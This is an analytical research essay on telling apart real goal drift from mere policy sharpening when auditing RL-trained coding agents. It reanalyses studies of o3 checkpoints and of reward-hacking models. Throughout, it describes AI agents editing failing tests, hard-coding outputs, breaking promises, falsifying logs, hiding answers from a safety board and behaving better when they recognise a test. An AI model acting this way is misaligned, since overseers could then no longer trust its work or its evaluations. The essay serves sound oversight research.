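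Adding up the probabilities of many wordings, collected from both checkpoints, gives a better estimate of the action's total probability, but the totals may not follow the sharpening line. The earlier agent with one kind of shortcut and six kinds of repair went from a 40% shortcut rate to 73% through sharpening alone. On the plot, the shortcut's log-odds against all repairs would move from −0.41 to 0.98 and look like a reversal. Its log-odds against any single repair would move from 1.39 to 2.77, which is on the line with slope 2. The auditor should therefore run the slope test on individual outputs and use the totals to report how common the behaviour is.

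Asking the model to choose between options labelled A and B avoids the problem, since each action then has a single token. But an agent's answer to a multiple-choice question about editing tests may not match what it does with a real test file open, so the auditor should check a sample of these answers against actual runs.

### Noise and access

Identical requests can return slightly different log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks and found that the values fluctuated around their averages. Batching and hardware differences contribute. Auditors can average repeated scores and alternate between the two checkpoints on the same system, so that they don't mistake a change in the system for a change in the model.

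Access is a bigger obstacle for outsiders. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter (164 of 710) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.01%, an auditor learns only that every unlisted token has a probability of at most 0.01%. The auditor couldn't detect a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000. Studying very rare actions through log-probabilities therefore requires open weights or the developer's cooperation.

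It is possible to detect changes from output tokens alone. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts on which the two likeliest tokens are almost tied. For a small change in the weights, their measure of how easily a test can detect it is

SNR² = Var(Δz) / T²

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio, Δz is the change in each token's logit, and the variance weights tokens by their probability. If one token's logit is clearly the highest, that token gets nearly all the probability at low temperature T, so the variance falls towards zero faster than T² and the change becomes undetectable. If two tokens are tied for the highest logit, the variance generally stays above zero, so the ratio grows without limit as T falls.

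The researchers find such prompts by sending each random input three times at the lowest available temperature and keeping the inputs whose outputs differ. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial models they tested. The test costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only output tokens.

Prompts where two options start out tied are too sensitive to be informative on their own in a drift audit. Sharpening leaves a tie unchanged, so if the model comes to clearly favor one option, something else must have caused it. But at T = 0.01, a shift of only 0.05 in the log-odds makes the model choose one option 99.3% of the time, and almost any further training could produce a shift that small.

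## How can held-out probe tasks separate narrowing from a new objective?

Held-out probe tasks are choices that were not in either checkpoint's training, and an audit needs two kinds. Neutral probes have no bearing on the goal under audit, so they show how much the policy has sharpened. Conflict probes are choices where the best action differs between two candidate objectives, such as whether to repair a bug or edit the test that exposed it.

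### Why training tasks cannot settle the question

Training tasks usually reward both the intended goal and its proxies. A coding agent that aims for working code and one that aims for passing tests both score well if the tests are sound. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that a model that pursues its grader's approval behaves exactly as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

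The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training.

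The levels with a moved coin were conflict probes, and a later replication shows why the raw rate on such probes can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that moved and jumped rightwards at random got it in 55.50%. Without knowing what an agent indifferent to the coin would score, researchers could mistake the trained agent's rate for partial success.

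Training tasks have another drawback. Jin and colleagues found that entropy falls most on prompts like those used in training, and if both checkpoints take the same action in more than 99.9% of runs, there is little left to compare. The probes should still be the same general kind of task as the training tasks, which for a coding agent means unfamiliar bugs in unfamiliar code.

### Reading conflict probes against neutral ones

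The table shows a hypothetical early checkpoint and two possible successors. One has only sharpened, with k = 2. The other has sharpened by the same factor and also shifted towards shortcuts.

| Probe | Early | Sharpened only | Sharpened and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: runs the style checker first | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral: adds a changelog entry | 65% | 78% | 78% |
| Neutral: writes a loop, not a one-line expression | 30% | 16% | 16% |
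| Conflict: edits the failing test | 35% | 22% | 54% |
| Conflict: hard-codes the expected output | 60% | 69% | 90% |

An auditor who looked only at hard-coding would see both successors get worse. The auditor can correct for this by using the neutral probes, whose log-odds doubled. Doubling the conflict probes' log-odds too gives expected rates of 22% for test editing and 69% for hard-coding. The first successor matches both predictions, while the second exceeds both by about 1.4 in log-odds.

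To put the late log-odds on the early checkpoint's scale, the auditor divides them by k. The second successor's shortcut rates then become 52% and 75%, compared with 35% and 60% at the early checkpoint. The log-odds of taking the shortcut have risen by about 0.7 on both probes. This agreement matters because a general shift towards shortcuts should appear in more than one probe.

The prediction is less certain than the early rate it comes from, because multiplying the early log-odds by k also multiplies their sampling error. With 400 runs of the test-editing probe, the predicted 22% has a 95% interval of about 16% to 30%, even if the auditor knows k exactly. A late rate of 54% is well outside that range, but 28% would be inside it.

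These probes test only for sharpening, but tilting could also produce the second successor's shift. To test for tilting, the auditor also needs neutral probes whose options earn different rewards, and the reference policy's log-odds on every probe.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes several checks that suit this design, although the drift in that study came from fine-tuning on bad medical and financial advice. One is a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should here give k close to 1 and no residual shift. Another is a known dose, a deliberate change of known strength that shows whether the method can detect it. For choices that depend on a single token, running the early checkpoint at a temperature of 0.5 is a known dose of sharpening. The neutral probes should then give k close to 2,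 and the conflict probes should show no shift beyond that sharpening.

Kaplan also wrote each of 60 questions in six wordings and treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. If an agent answered all six wordings alike, counting them separately would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4. In a preliminary run, a single score across all seven traits did not change, although two of the traits did. Kaplan used that run to choose which traits to test, then wrote new questions for them so that a chance result in the first run couldn't carry over into the second.

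### What makes a neutral probe valid

Above all, training must not have changed the preference that the neutral probe measures. Suppose training also rewarded tidy code, so that the auditor estimates k = 3 from the style-checker and changelog probes when the true value is 2. The auditor would then expect the checkpoint that only sharpened to edit tests in 14% of runs and hard-code outputs in 77%, but the real rates are 22% and 69%. The agent would seem to have moved towards shortcuts on the test-editing probe and away from them on the hard-coding probe.

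The direction in which conflict probes appear to move can help an auditor catch an overestimate of k. An overestimate makes every probe appear to move towards an even split, while a real shift moves them all towards the same objective. The conflict probes should therefore include some that start below 50% and some that start above it, because the two cases look the same if all the probes start on one side.

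Neutral probes should also match the conflict probes in format and length. A one-word answer to a multiple-choice question and a decision made after 30 tool calls may sharpen by quite different amounts. The number of ways to carry out each option also matters, because sharpening can reverse which of two categories is more likely when each category pools several outputs.

The starting rate determines how much a neutral probe reveals about k:

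| Early rate | Late rate if k = 2 | Late rate if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% |

There is almost nothing to multiply near 50%, and the auditor would need many thousands of runs to tell the two factors apart near 0% or 100%. Token log-probabilities solve the second problem but not the first.

The reasoning setting must match too, because reasoning can hide a shift. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful content. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the share rose, in line with readings of the model's internal activations. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift, and even meaningless filler text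 seemed to hide some. An auditor who gave one checkpoint more room to reason could mistake the effect for a difference in objectives, so it is safer to run both kinds of probe with reasoning on and off.

### Why crossing 50% is stronger evidence

In the first table, the shifted checkpoint's test editing rose from 35% to 54%, and its hard-coding rose from 60% to 90%. The rise in test editing rules out pure sharpening even without the neutral probes, because sharpening can't move a two-way choice across 50%, however unevenly training sharpened different tasks. The rise in hard-coding would fit pure sharpening with k = 5.4, so the auditor can reject that explanation only by trusting the estimate of k = 2 from the neutral probes.

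The same reasoning applies to a conflict probe reported in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. During capabilities training, a model increasingly followed hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. Sharpening could have strengthened this tendency if it was already dominant at the early checkpoint, but could not have reversed an initial tendency to follow the instructions.

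An observed rate of 54% over 400 runs has a 95% interval of about 49% to 59%, so the auditor would need more runs to establish that the rate has crossed 50%. The rule also holds only for a choice between two single outputs, because with several options, sharpening alone can push one option's share past 50%.

Even a genuine crossing doesn't show that the agent has a new objective, because tilting can reverse a choice under a fixed reward. The agent may have become able to carry out an action it used to attempt and abandon, come to expect that nobody will check, or stopped paying attention to the part of the prompt that creates the conflict.

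### When entropy holds steady but the reasoning stops responding

An auditor might also make the opposite error and conclude from steady entropy that the policy has not narrowed, when its reasoning no longer depends on the task. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2* and found it repeatedly in agents trained with reinforcement learning.

Their analysis splits the variety of an agent's reasoning into two parts:

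H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is everything in the agent's context before it reasons, and Z is the reasoning it writes. H(Z) is the variety of reasoning across all inputs. H(Z | X) is the variety of reasoning for a single input, which entropy logs track. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much information the reasoning carries about which input produced it.

A small example shows the four combinations that Wang and colleagues distinguish. An agent faces two equally common bugs and has four possible plans, A to D. Where the table lists two plans, the agent picks each with equal probability.

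| Regime | Plans for bug 1 | Plans for bug 2 | H(Z \| X) | I(X; Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | A or B | C or D | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Template collapse | A or B | A or B | 0.69 | 0 |
| Compressed reasoning | A | C | 0 | 0.69 |
| Low-entropy collapse | A | A | 0 | 0 |

An entropy log doesn't separate the first row from the second. It also doesn't separate the third row, where the agent is predictable but still responds to the bug, from the fourth, where the agent doesn't respond to it.

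Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so the team estimates it by retrieval. They take the reasoning generated for a batch of prompts, have the model score each text under every prompt in the batch, and count how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. A second measure takes a text's average log-probability per token under the true prompt and subtracts its average under a mixture of all the prompts. Both measures use text that training has already produced, so an auditor with log-probability access could apply them to two checkpoints.

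The experiments mostly used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and compared four training algorithms over up to 400 rounds of 128 attempts each. They covered seven environments: a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, navigation on slippery ice, mathematics questions, a number game, question answering with search, online shopping and programming. Without intervention, retrieval accuracy fell early, before the success rate did, while entropy within each input stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

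Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all attempts earn nearly the same reward. The advantages are then close to zero, so the reward hardly affects the update. The entropy bonus and the penalty for straying from the reference policy still apply at full strength, and they affect the update in the same way whatever the prompt. When the team sorted prompts by reward variance, the part of the update due to reward grew with the variance, while the part due to the penalty and bonus stayed flat.

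To test this causally, they trained four separate Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts.

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The first and last agents have similar entropy, but one succeeds almost twice as often. The remedy is to train in each round only on the prompts with the most reward variance. With PPO, a common algorithm, this raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average over four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5%. The average improved in all 11 combinations of model, algorithm and input type that the team tested, though success rates on some individual tasks fell slightly.

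A low mutual-information measure doesn't always mean a worse agent. In another Sokoban comparison, the team kept every prompt but trained only on each one's best and worst attempts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. The mathematical argument is also limited because it uses advantages that are not divided by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide them, which would cancel much of the weakening on any prompt where rewards vary at all.

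Wang and colleagues measured reasoning, not goals, but the same loss of responsiveness in an agent's actions would mislead a drift audit. Suppose an early checkpoint edits a failing test in 30% of runs when the test is correct and in 70% when the user has said it is out of date. The late checkpoint edits it in 70% of runs in both cases. An auditor who used only the correct test would see the rate rise from 30% to 70%, crossing 50%, while the entropy of the choice stayed at 0.61 nats. This would look like a new preference for cheating, although the agent has only stopped taking account of whether the test is correct.

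Auditors can detect template collapse by running each conflict probe in two versions that differ only in which action serves the goal. A general shift towards editing tests would add to the log-odds in both versions, raising the 30% rate to 70% and the 70% rate to about 93%. The gap between the versions would remain, whereas in template collapse it disappears.

### When the agent recognises the test

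Probes are tests, and many current models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-model families. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores don't measure how often models consider the question unprompted.

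If a model recognizes more often at a later checkpoint that it is being tested, its results can change on conflict probes but not on neutral ones. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share for capability tests stayed at zero. Neutral probes that resembled ordinary engineering tasks would not have revealed the change.

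Suppose an agent edits tests in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect it is being evaluated, and in 20% when it does. With the o3 figures, its overall rate would fall from 59% to 52%, which would look like an improvement even though its behaviour when unobserved had not changed. In o3, however, more reasoning about oversight did not always mean better behaviour. In one scenario, where the model could hide power-seeking survey answers from a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it started.

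Open models let auditors track in more detail when test recognition grows. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) ran 444 safety prompts eight times each on checkpoints from every stage of training. Mentions of being tested were already common after supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference tuning, and then grew by about half on average during reinforcement learning. A comparison across stages could therefore show a rise or a fall, depending on which checkpoints the auditor picked.

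How much this distorts results is less clear. Bharadwaj and Kirk built on Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), which found that about 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test, and that these responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even if mentioning a test caused the whole difference, it would raise the average refusal rate by only about one percentage point. It may not cause the whole difference, since prompts that look like tests also tend to invite refusal. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same prompt, the gap varied widely between checkpoints but seemed to grow during reinforcement learning. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour, and found that the most test-like probes in the medical-advice study drifted no less than the others.

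How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real conversations using the internal activations of all six models they studied, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. On individual prompts, the internal signal and the models' statements barely agreed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints to their code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, the difference in type-hint use between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another.

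The same doubt affects comparisons with a released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested a late o3 checkpoint and the deployed model in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs. Reasoning about oversight and reward fell from 54.9% of samples at the checkpoint to 2.7% in the deployed model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They can't yet tell whether the model had come to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight and reward.

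Some conflict probes are easy to recognise as tests because they spell out the conflict. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a stated contrast between grader and user as a test and siding with the user. This is partly why they instilled beliefs about the grader by fine-tuning on synthetic documents instead of stating them in the prompt. Heidari and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

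Auditors can reduce the problem by placing the neutral choice inside the conflict scenario. For example, an agent deciding whether to edit a failing test also has to name a variable and choose which file to open first. If the agent suspects it is being evaluated, it will suspect this during both the neutral and the conflict choices, although the suspicion may still change only the choice that seems to matter. The auditor can also ask each checkpoint to classify the probes as evaluations or real use. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can underestimate some models' ability to do this, and that how much a transcript looks like an evaluation depends partly on which model wrote it. Both checkpoints should therefore classify the same transcripts, with questions chosen separately for each checkpoint.

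## Did grader-following rise across the o3 checkpoints, or did old preferences sharpen?

Højmark and colleagues report the underlying rates for only one test. In that test, the late o3 checkpoint followed its grader in a way that sharpening of the early checkpoint's preferences can't explain. Their larger set of results, on coding style, is weaker evidence because sharpening could have produced much of the rise. Exponential tilting under an unchanged reward could explain both sets of results.

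### How the documents set the grader against another authority

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They change that belief with synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treat some claim as true, and the researchers train a checkpoint to predict the text. The documents describe what an authority rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the checkpoint has no behaviour to copy.

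Documents about a single authority didn't reveal whose preference a model was following. In one trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model used list comprehensions, but it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law.

The contrastive version gives two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of a checkpoint learns that the grader wants list comprehensions and users want loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. The score compares how often the two copies write comprehensions:

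gap = log-odds(when the grader wants them) − log-odds(when users want them)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team used four authorities: the grader, people who use language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. With six pairs of authorities, three style choices (comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and two ways of handling errors) and two directions, the team finetuned each checkpoint 36 times. The four checkpoints came from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The team ran each finetuned copy about 300 times on each of 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these put the coding inside an ethical dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the team scored only the style of the code.

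To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different authority. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the authority it had been trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training did move it towards users.

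This check shows that the sign of a gap usually identifies the favoured authority. It doesn't show that a larger gap means a stronger preference, because sharpening also increases log-odds. Sampling one finetuned model at temperatures of 1 and 0.5 would have tested this directly. If the gap roughly doubled at 0.5, that would show its size also depends on randomness.

### The promise-breaking result

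The team also used documents about honesty. In one condition, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two swap preferences. The test is a coding task that the agent can complete only with a restricted file-editing tool. A supervisor grants the necessary rights only if the agent promises never to use that tool, so the agent must either break its promise or leave the task unfinished.

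| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.21 |

The early log-odds are −0.41 and −1.15, and the late ones are 1.90 and −2.31. The gap grew by a factor of 5.6, so an auditor who saw only the gaps could attribute the whole change to sharpening with k = 5.6.

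Sharpening cannot explain both changes. The early rates were 40% and 24%, both below 50%, so sharpening would lower both. With k = 5.6, they would fall to 9% and 0.2% respectively. The observed fall from 24% to 9% fits sharpening with k = 2, but the same factor would have lowered the other rate from 40% to 31%, and it rose to 87%.

Sampling error is too small to reconcile the early rate with sharpening. With about 300 runs, the 95% interval for the early rate of 40% is roughly 35% to 46%. Sharpening with k = 2 would have needed an early rate of 72% to reach 87%.

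Variation between finetunes is a more serious concern, because each rate comes from a single finetune. Højmark and colleagues repeated one style finetune five times on a smaller model and got rates between 82% and 86%. That narrow range is reassuring, but it probably understates the variation, since any two of the five runs shared more than 80% of their documents.

In a second test, where an agent faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, the gap between the two beliefs was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

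### Could the starting point have moved?

Reinforcement learning came before finetuning on the documents, so it could have sharpened the model's own leaning, which the documents could then have shifted. The comparison so far instead treats the finetuned late checkpoint as a sharpened copy of the finetuned early one.

That account can explain the 87% but not the 9%. If the documents added the same amounts to the log-odds at both checkpoints, the gap between the two conditions would have stayed at 0.75, and a late rate of 87% in one would imply 76% in the other.

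Another possibility is that the model's own leaning and the effects of the documents grew by different factors. The rates before finetuning count against this. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. At the late checkpoint, the documents in which the grader rewards completion left it near the original rate, while the others cut it to 9%. No single factor greater than 1 could both nearly remove one effect and enlarge the other.

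Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient, which would reduce promise-breaking regardless of what the grader rewards. This suggests splitting the documents' effect into a general increase in honesty and a shift towards whatever the grader rewards. Suppose, for example, that the early checkpoint broke its promise in 80% of runs before finetuning, and the late one in 87%.

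| Part of the log-odds | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own leaning | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| General push towards honesty | −2.17 | −2.11 |
| Pull of the grader, in either direction | 0.37 | 2.11 |

On these numbers, the push towards honesty hardly changed, while the pull of the grader grew more than fivefold. The 80% is an assumption, but it doesn't affect the growth in the grader's pull, because that pull is half the gap.

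If training strengthens one influence on a choice and leaves the others about the same, it changes their relative weight, which is what an auditor means by a change in preference. General sharpening would have strengthened all the influences. One could still call this sharpening that affected only the model's responses to its grader, but it would also be a change in preference.

### Could a fixed reward have done it?

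Tilting is harder to rule out, because it can reverse a majority choice without any change in the reward. The natural reference policy is the o3 model from before this reinforcement-learning run, finetuned on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues didn't test that model, but the tilting formula gives the rates it would need to have for tilting to explain the results.

If the reward's weight, 1/β, grew by a factor m between the two checkpoints, then in each condition

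reference log-odds = (m × early log-odds − late log-odds) / (m − 1)

| Growth in the reward's weight, m | Required reference rate if grader rewards completion | Required reference rate if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 50% |
| 5.6 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 34% | 26% |

If m = 2, the original model would have had to defy its grader strongly, which seems unlikely. If m = 5.6, it would only have had to ignore the grader, breaking its promise in 29% of runs regardless of the grader's criteria. That is quite plausible for a model that has had little training with graders.

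The formula doesn't directly cover this case, because it describes outputs that earned reward in training, and the beliefs about promises came from documents the model saw afterwards. The tilting explanation therefore assumes that training reinforced a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, and that this habit carried over to the new beliefs. Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework from Apollo Research and its collaborators, is meant to measure this kind of pressure.

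Tilting would be consistent with Højmark and colleagues' main claim that reinforcement learning made the model more reward-seeking, because steadily reinforcing one habit can have that effect. But it would count against the stronger claim that the model acquired a new objective partway through the run.

### Could many outputs have hidden behind one rate?

"Kept its promise" covers many different transcripts. The agent might report failure, ask for help or try to edit the file some other way. Sharpening the distribution over complete outputs can turn a minority category into the majority, so a 40% rate could in principle rise to 87%.

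With k = 2, this would happen if the agent had one way of breaking its promise and 15 equally likely ways of keeping it. But in the other condition, where the rate fell from 24% to 9%, the same k requires only one way of keeping it. The task and tools were identical, so only the documents could explain the difference. They might narrow the ways of keeping the promise somewhat, since they describe an agent that honestly admits failure, and a model could settle on that response when it believes the grader rewards it. But a difference of 15 to 1 seems unlikely. Counting the distinct endings in the early checkpoint's transcripts would show whether the difference is that large.

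### Could the late model have used the documents more?

A late checkpoint might be no more inclined to follow its grader than an early one, but recall the documents more often during a task. The gap was 16 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one. If the documents affect behaviour only in runs where the model recalls them, a fivefold increase in recall would be enough to explain the difference.

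Recall during tasks did increase. Højmark and colleagues compared runs with similar amounts of reasoning on the ten evaluations with dilemmas. Among the fifth of runs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned an authority's style preference rose from roughly 1% to 11% across the checkpoints. Early and late checkpoints did about equally well when asked directly what each authority wanted. The late model therefore brought up the documents more often without knowing more about them.

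Sharpening is a poor explanation for this increase too, since it normally makes a rare line of thought rarer. (There are many ways to mention a grader, so the category problem applies here as well.)

To control for recall, the team recalculated the style gaps using only runs whose reasoning stated at least one authority's preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew for every pair that included the grader, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of the ten dilemma evaluations, and none on several. The remaining early runs are unusual, and may come from tasks or lines of reasoning where the model was already thinking about grading. The filtered comparison is useful but doesn't settle the question, and it covers coding style but not promises.

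Whether more frequent recall counts as a change of objective is partly a matter of definition. If the late model thinks of its grader more often because training rewarded such thoughts, Højmark and colleagues could reasonably call it more reward-seeking. If it has just become better at using any background knowledge, they would be measuring capability. The late model almost never mentioned the other authorities, which favours the explanation that training rewarded thoughts about the grader.

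### What the coding-style results add

The style results cover all four checkpoints and all six pairs of authorities. For each pair, the team averaged the gap over the three style choices and 14 evaluations, then estimated the probability that this average was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Pair | Probability that the gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and OpenAI's leadership | 1.000 |
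| Grader and EU law | 1.000 |
| Users and OpenAI's leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and EU law | 0.980 |
| OpenAI's leadership and EU law | 0.835 |

The rise was less consistent in individual evaluations. It was clear on short Python tasks and on the promise task, where the probability of a rise was at least 0.99 for every pair with the grader. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap between the grader and users grew was 0.171, so it more likely shrank. In the ten added evaluations, the probability of a rise exceeded 0.95 in 20 of the 30 results for pairs with the grader.

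These probabilities allow for chance differences between runs but not between finetunes. The same six finetunes supply all 14 evaluations for a given pair and checkpoint, so an unusual finetune would affect all 14, and adding evaluations wouldn't average out its effect. A probability of 1.000 is therefore overconfident, although agreement among three separate pairs makes a fluke unlikely.

Højmark and colleagues argue that the change is specific to the grader, because the gaps between other authorities stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against the idea that later checkpoints follow any document more readily, but weak evidence against sharpening, which multiplies gaps. If the gap between the grader and users starts at 1.0 and the gap between users and the leadership starts at 0.05, tripling both gives 3.0 and 0.15, and the second will look flat on any graph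 large enough to show the first.

The other gaps do seem to have started that small. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, on OpenAI's alignment blog) describes them as near zero. This is probably because the models hardly ever reasoned about users, the leadership or EU law, so documents about those authorities had little effect for sharpening to multiply. One of the three gaps, between users and EU law, probably did grow.

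The published comparisons on coding style therefore do not rule out sharpening. An existing preference for the grader could have grown while negligible preferences among the other authorities stayed negligible.

### A control that did not start near zero

A simpler experiment from the same project provides a better control. The team stated the authorities' preferences in the prompt instead of finetuning. Both checkpoints then sided with OpenAI's leadership over users, by 55 to 61 percentage points at the early checkpoint and 27 to 58 at the late one, depending on where in the prompt the preferences appeared.

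The gap between the two rates mostly shrank, whereas general sharpening should have widened it. For example, doubling the log-odds would turn early rates of 78% and 22%, a gap of 56 points, into 93% and 7%, a gap of 85 points. The shrinking gap is the clearest sign in the paper that the late checkpoint's behavior was not simply a sharper version of the early one's.

But stating preferences in the prompt also removed the consistent rise in grader-following. When the preferences were in the user's message, the gap between the grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points, but the gap between the grader and the leadership fell from 50 to 48. When they were in the other two positions, the grader gaps were larger at the early checkpoint.

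Højmark and colleagues think the prompt version fails as a measure, mainly because the late checkpoint reasoned more about whether it was being tested. The late checkpoint also followed instructions less well in general, scoring lower on a standard benchmark. Either problem could also have hidden some sharpening in the gap between the leadership and users. An auditor should therefore be cautious about using that gap as evidence against sharpening, and can't dismiss the prompt version only where it disagrees with the finetuning results.

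### Which confounds did the team test?

An appendix to the paper considers eight other explanations for the growing style gap, but neither entropy nor sampling temperature is among them. Four concern the documents: whether later checkpoints reason about them more, recall them more accurately, find some of them less believable, or associate coding with graders in general. The other four are longer reasoning, starting rates close to 0% or 100%, the removal of garbled responses, and the use of log-odds.

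The check on log-odds comes closest to ruling out sharpening. The team recalculated every gap in percentage points, and the average gap still grew for all three pairs that include the grader. This rules out a quirk of the log-odds scale near 0% and 100% as the cause, but sharpening can widen gaps in percentage points too. With k = 3, sharpening turns rates of 60% and 40% into 77% and 23%, which widens the gap from 20 points to 54.

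Data from another of these checks can serve as a rough neutral probe. Before any finetuning, Højmark and colleagues measured how often each checkpoint used the three styles on 100 short Python tasks. These choices have no bearing on honesty or on whom the model obeys, so general sharpening should have made them more one-sided. The choices about comprehensions and quotes became only somewhat more one-sided at later checkpoints. The error-handling choice was about equally one-sided at all four checkpoints, and no style reached 0% or 100%.

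That suggests mild sharpening at most. If all log-odds had grown by a factor of 5.6, the amount needed to explain the promise-breaking gap, an 80% preference for comprehensions would have become 99.96%.

The probe's rates are averages over tasks, though, so they can fail to show sharpening. A model that always uses comprehensions on 80 tasks and never on the other 20 has an 80% rate however much it sharpens. Rates for each task would show whether the model's less certain choices had become more certain. Training may also have rewarded some styles directly, which could change the rates too.

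### The reward-hacking models

If reinforcement learning makes models follow their graders, the effect should be strongest in models that learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. It had trained both on coding tasks until they learned to pass the unit tests by editing the test files.

Højmark and colleagues applied the same finetuning to these models and to the originals. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and its reward-hacking version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average was 2 points for the original and 15 for the reward-hacking version. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the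 models seem to have learned something broader than one specific exploit.

Redwood's training was also reinforcement learning, so sharpening is a rival explanation here. If the rates were symmetrical around 50%, a gap of 33 points would mean 66.5% and 33.5%, and a gap of 86 points would mean 93% and 7%. Sharpening with k = 3.8 would turn the first pair into the second. The original Kimi K2.5's gap was too close to zero to give a useful estimate of k.

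These models therefore support the claim that this kind of training increases the measured gap, but they can't show whether the increase came from a stronger preference or less randomness.

### The attempted replication on Olmo 3

All the evidence on how grader-following changes during a run comes from one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt, made during a course called ARENA 9.0, to replicate the increase in grader-following on Olmo 3. The author gave contrastive documents to published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the same increase.

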